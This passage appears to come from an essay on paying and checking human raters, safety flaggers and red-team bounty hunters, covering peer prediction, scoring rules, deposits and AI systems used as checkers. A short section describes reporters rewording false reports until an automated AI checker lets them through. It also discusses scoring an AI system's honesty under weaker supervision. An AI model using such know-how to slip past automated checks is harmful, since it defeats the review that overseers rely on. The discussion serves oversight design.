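The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, but with only 45 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Since everyone was offered the same bonus, the experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

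The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too. On a real project, a rater could read just enough to get the obvious pairs right and guess on the close calls, which seemed to matter most in Wu's experiments. Choosing golden questions with a reward model adds another risk. If that model has learned to score refusals higher, raters who correctly prefer a helpful answer could lose their bonus unless the experts notice the error.

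### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving raters some pairs a second time and checking whether they make the same choice. If θ is again the share of pairs that a rater labels carefully, her two choices match with probability

1/2 + θ·(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how unstable a careful person's choices are. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches herself 95% of the time, and one who guesses on 40% of the pairs does so 77% of the time. About 40 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Comparing them with an expert took about 480.

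The advantage depends on δ being small. When δ is 0.5, the matching rates are 75% and 65%, and the company needs about 220 repeats. Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests people's choices may not be very stable. Liu, Wang and colleagues support their method with theory and calculations on existing datasets, not with an experiment on paid raters.

The check is also easy to beat. A rater who always chooses the longer answer, or always the refusal, gives perfectly consistent answers. The company can catch a rater who always clicks on the left by reversing the order of the answers, but it needs golden questions to catch one who always picks the longer answer or the refusal.

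### Paying raters who agree

Paying a rater when her answer matches another rater's doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it discourages her from reporting an unusual opinion. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a remedy called peer prediction. Its example uses product reviews, but the same numbers work for safety flags.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are fine and half are doubtful. Each fine answer is called harmless by 85% of raters, and each doubtful one by only 45%. A rater reads an answer she thinks is harmful. It is probably one of the doubtful ones, but there is still a 54% chance that the next rater will call it harmless. If she is paid only for agreeing with that rater, she is more likely to be paid if she calls it harmless too. If she does, the company loses a report it wanted.

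Peer prediction treats a rater's report as a forecast of what the next rater will say. If she reports "harmful", the company records a 54% chance that the next rater will say "harmless". If she reports "harmless", it records a 71% chance. The company then scores the forecast, for example by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the next rater's actual report, and pays her according to the score. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser calculate in a 2004 draft that if her honest report is "harmful", it earns an average of −0.69 points, while a false report of "harmless" earns −0.75. The company can add a constant and convert the points into money.

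This works only if the company knows the percentages and the other raters are honest. If everyone calls every answer harmless, each rater scores −0.34, while honest raters score about −0.63 on average. Raters therefore earn more if they all ignore the answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, deal with this by subtracting the agreement that would happen by chance. For each item, a rater earns

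reward = A − B

where A is 1 if she agrees with another rater on that item and 0 if she doesn't. B is how often the two would agree if each flagged items at random at their usual rates, which the company estimates from their other work. Suppose 20% of answers are harmful and a careful rater judges 90% of answers correctly.

| What both raters do | Agreement | Expected by chance | Average reward |
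|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 26% at random | 61.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Flag the fifth of answers that mention medicine | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays better than the one in which everybody works hard and reports honestly. But they assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. In the last row, that assumption fails because spotting a medical word takes almost no effort, and raters who all do it agree more often than careful readers do. Raters could do just as well by all using the same chatbot.

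The reward also becomes very small when problems are rare. If only 2% of answers are harmful, careful raters earn 0.025 per item, about an eighth as much. The company can multiply the payments, but that makes each rater's income depend more on luck.

### What people did under these rules

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction as a game on Mechanical Turk. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of candy, reported which kind it was, and earned money based on how that report compared with the other players' reports. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect $0.91 each, but if everyone always reported the same candy, they earned $1.20 or $1.50. Most players learned to do that.

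The researchers then changed the rule so that making identical claims paid $0.15 and telling the truth paid about $0.50. Players stopped making identical claims but still didn't tell the truth. Most players whose pay didn't depend on their peers did tell the truth.

The game made coordination unusually easy. The same few people played together for 20 or 30 rounds, saw a summary of each other's past claims, and knew that false claims were acceptable. Raters who never meet would find it harder to coordinate, although the workers in the planet experiment's pilot did compare their earnings on forums. Telling the truth in the game also took no effort, so the game couldn't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder.

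Other results are more favourable. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 ways of motivating ordinary people on Mechanical Turk to judge online content, including money, social appeals and mixtures of the two. According to Yin and colleagues, two schemes in which pay depended on other workers' answers produced better work. One of them used a description of the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that favours answers which turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The answer then scores

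ln(share who gave it / share people predicted)

If 10% of raters flag an item and they had predicted 5%, a flag scores 0.69 and no flag scores −0.05.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested this method against a payment much like pay per flag. They showed people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. In some experiments, people earned a little money for every item they claimed to recognise, whether or not the claim was true, and they claimed to recognise more of the invented ones. Adding truth-serum pay removed almost all of this exaggeration.

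It is hard to know how much of that was due to the scoring rule. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such experiments, points out that researchers usually tell people honesty will earn them the most, without explaining why. Believing this may be enough to make people more honest. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people weren't told this and only saw their scores after each question, and they still made fewer false claims as they went on. But in another study in the review, truth-serum pay didn't change people's answers about their own health and well-being.

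The company's promise that honesty pays best may also be untrue, since it holds only if other people are honest. Raters who work on a project for months could find this out and stop believing the company.

Newer methods are designed for preference labels. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, combine a bonus with a penalty and assume that people who prefer A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay people according to how similarly they and another person rank several items. They tested their rule on simulated rankings and existing data about which sushi people like, not by paying raters.

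Using such scores to award a prize to the best raters can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees of honesty can fail when pay doesn't rise in a straight line with the score. For example, a rater who earns a bonus only by finishing in the top tenth may prefer a risky strategy with a lower average score. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem when there are only two possible answers.

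### Asking how sure people are

A flag doesn't show whether the rater was 51% or 99% sure. A company can instead ask for the probability that an answer is unsafe, find out the truth for a random sample, and pay by the quadratic scoring rule:

pay = $1 × (1 − (x − q)²)

Here q is the probability the rater reports, and x is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it isn't. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected pay in dollars is

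p·(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)·(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

She can change only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. She therefore expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, whatever she believes. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is unsafe, her expected payments are as follows.

| Probability she reports | Expected pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.70 |
| 30% | $0.79 |
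| 50% | $0.75 |
| 100% | $0.30 |

The company can then set its own threshold, for instance by sending every answer above 5% to a specialist, without changing how raters report. But it also has to check some of the answers that raters gave low probabilities. If it checked only the high ones, raters could report 0% to avoid being scored.

The rule gives raters little reason to read carefully when problems are rare. If 2% of answers are unsafe, someone who enters 2% every time without reading earns about $0.98 per checked answer, while a perfect judge earns $1. The company could pay only for improvement over that 2% guess, at a rate high enough to make careful reading worthwhile, but raters could then lose money through bad luck.

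Real people also misreport under rules that reward honesty. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a version of these rules that should work even for people who dislike risk. Participants already knew the true probability and only had to report it. When the researchers explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. A company might do better to tell raters that honesty pays best and give the formula to anyone who wants it. Unlike with peer prediction, the truth of that statement doesn't depend on what other raters do.

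A simpler option is to let people skip questions. In *Double or Nothing* (2014), each correct answer to a golden question (one whose answer is already known) multiplies a worker's bonus, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping leaves it unchanged. If a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 4/3, answering raises the expected bonus only for someone who is more than 75% sure, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The researchers ran preliminary trials on Mechanical Turk but expected workers to eventually look for ways to game the scheme. Raters might also skip most of the close comparisons, which a developer may need more than the easy ones.

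### Deposits for people who report faults

The effect of a deposit depends partly on how much money the reporter has. If the bounty is $500, the deposit is $50 and each possible flaw has a 25% chance of being real, reporting pays on average. Someone with $1,000 can afford 20 reports and will almost certainly be paid for at least one. Someone with $100 can afford only two and has a 56% chance of losing both deposits and having to stop, even though their reports are as good as the richer person's.

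Deposits are especially risky for newcomers, because they don't know how strict the checker is. A company could waive the deposit for their first few reports, but some people would open new accounts to get the waiver again. It could instead deduct deposits from earlier earnings, or keep them only for careless reports, as Cantina does. If the company keeps the forfeited money, it gains from rejecting valid reports, so it would be fairer to give that money away and let reporters appeal.

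There is little evidence on deposits. Yin and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Harris in which people did better work when rewards and penalties depended on its quality. This supports penalties in general, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned bug hunters or red-teamers to pay a deposit.

### Paying for the search and judging the results separately

A company can also pay people for the time they spend searching instead of for each report. Other people, who earn the same whatever they decide, then judge whether each report is valid and how serious it is. Searchers no longer earn more by submitting doubtful or exaggerated reports. The planet experiment supports paying for time, but it didn't have separate judges.

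The judges may be careless too, and Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser object that rating the raters only moves the problem up a level. That is true, but the judges have much less to read. In the first example, a rater flagged 100 of 1,000 answers. A judge could read those 100 and a random 200 of the other 900, without knowing which ones the rater had flagged. If 2 of the 200 turned out to be unsafe, the rater had probably missed about 9 in total. The random sample also lets the company estimate recall.

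Searchers paid by the hour may stop looking, so the company needs some reward for careful work that finds nothing. Suppose it pays 90 cents for each correct flag on a golden question and 10 cents for each harmless one that a rater correctly clears. Flagging is worthwhile when

p × 90 > (1 − p) × 10

or when p is above 10%. But if only 2% of the golden questions are unsafe, a rater who clears everything unread earns 9.8 cents per question. One who reads carefully, catching 90% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones, earns only 10.9 cents.

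The company can remove most of this free income by paying an hourly wage, adding 90 cents for each correct flag and deducting 10 cents for each false one. The threshold for flagging is still 10%, but clearing everything earns no bonus. If the company plants extra unsafe answers, it should reduce the reward for a correct flag, because flags will be correct more often than in ordinary work.

A red-teamer's report that they found nothing is worth paying for only if the company can tell that they searched. To check this, the company could keep a record of their attempts and plant known weaknesses in the system. Someone who finds seven out of ten planted weaknesses has probably searched well, although these may be easier to find than real ones. This proposal rests on reasoning about incentives and doesn't seem to have been tried with paid red-teamers.

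### AI systems as checkers

Human judges are expensive, so companies increasingly use AI systems to check reports or find problems that raters missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code and describe them, then used the results to train a model to write critiques. Although far weaker than today's models, it caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time.

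The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust how thorough its critiques were, and the more thorough ones included more real bugs but also more false ones, as happens when a human rater lowers her threshold for flagging. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

Newer systems invent fewer problems but still make errors of judgement, as when Anthropic's scanner reported ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities. A checker like Elastic's is good enough to rank reports for people to read, but a company that lets it decide payments gives reporters a reason to look for its mistakes. If each rewording of a false report has a 5% chance of getting past the checker, the chance that at least one of 14 rewordings gets through is better than even. The company can limit resubmissions and have a person confirm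 every payment.

An AI checker may also know less than the system it is checking. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction for this case. A weak model predicts how one AI system will answer a question, then reads a second system's answer and predicts again. If the probability it gives to the first system's actual answer rises from 20% to 40%, the second system's answer scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. The idea is that honest and informative answers make other answers easier to predict.

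A company could score human flags in the same way, by how much a rater's explanation helps an AI checker predict an independent reviewer's verdict. But AI systems that share a mistake also make each other easier to predict, as do raters who share a prejudice, so the company would still need some answers it knows to be right.

### Which designs suit which work

| Work | Design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
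| Rater flags | Pay for time, with harmless and harmful golden questions | Experiments support time pay and golden questions separately; the combination rests on theory |
| Rater flags | Probabilities scored by the quadratic rule | Theory; an experiment found frequent misreporting |
| Rater flags | Truth-serum pay alongside other rewards | Experiments on claims of recognition, not on safety flags |
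| Red-team bounties | Payment for valid findings, with a deposit | Theory and some companies' practice |
| Red-team bounties | Pay for time spent searching, with separate judges | Theory, with indirect support from the planet experiment |
| Red-team bounties | AI check first, human decision on payment | Elastic's comparison with its engineers; theory on gaming |
| Preference labels | Bonus for passing golden questions | Theory on effort; a small experiment on telling raters apart |
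| Preference labels | Repeated pairs, alongside golden questions | Theory and calculations on existing data |
| Preference labels | Pay for agreement beyond chance | Theory; experiments on related rules gave mixed results |
| Preference labels | Option to skip, with a bonus that multiplies | Theory and preliminary trials on other tasks |
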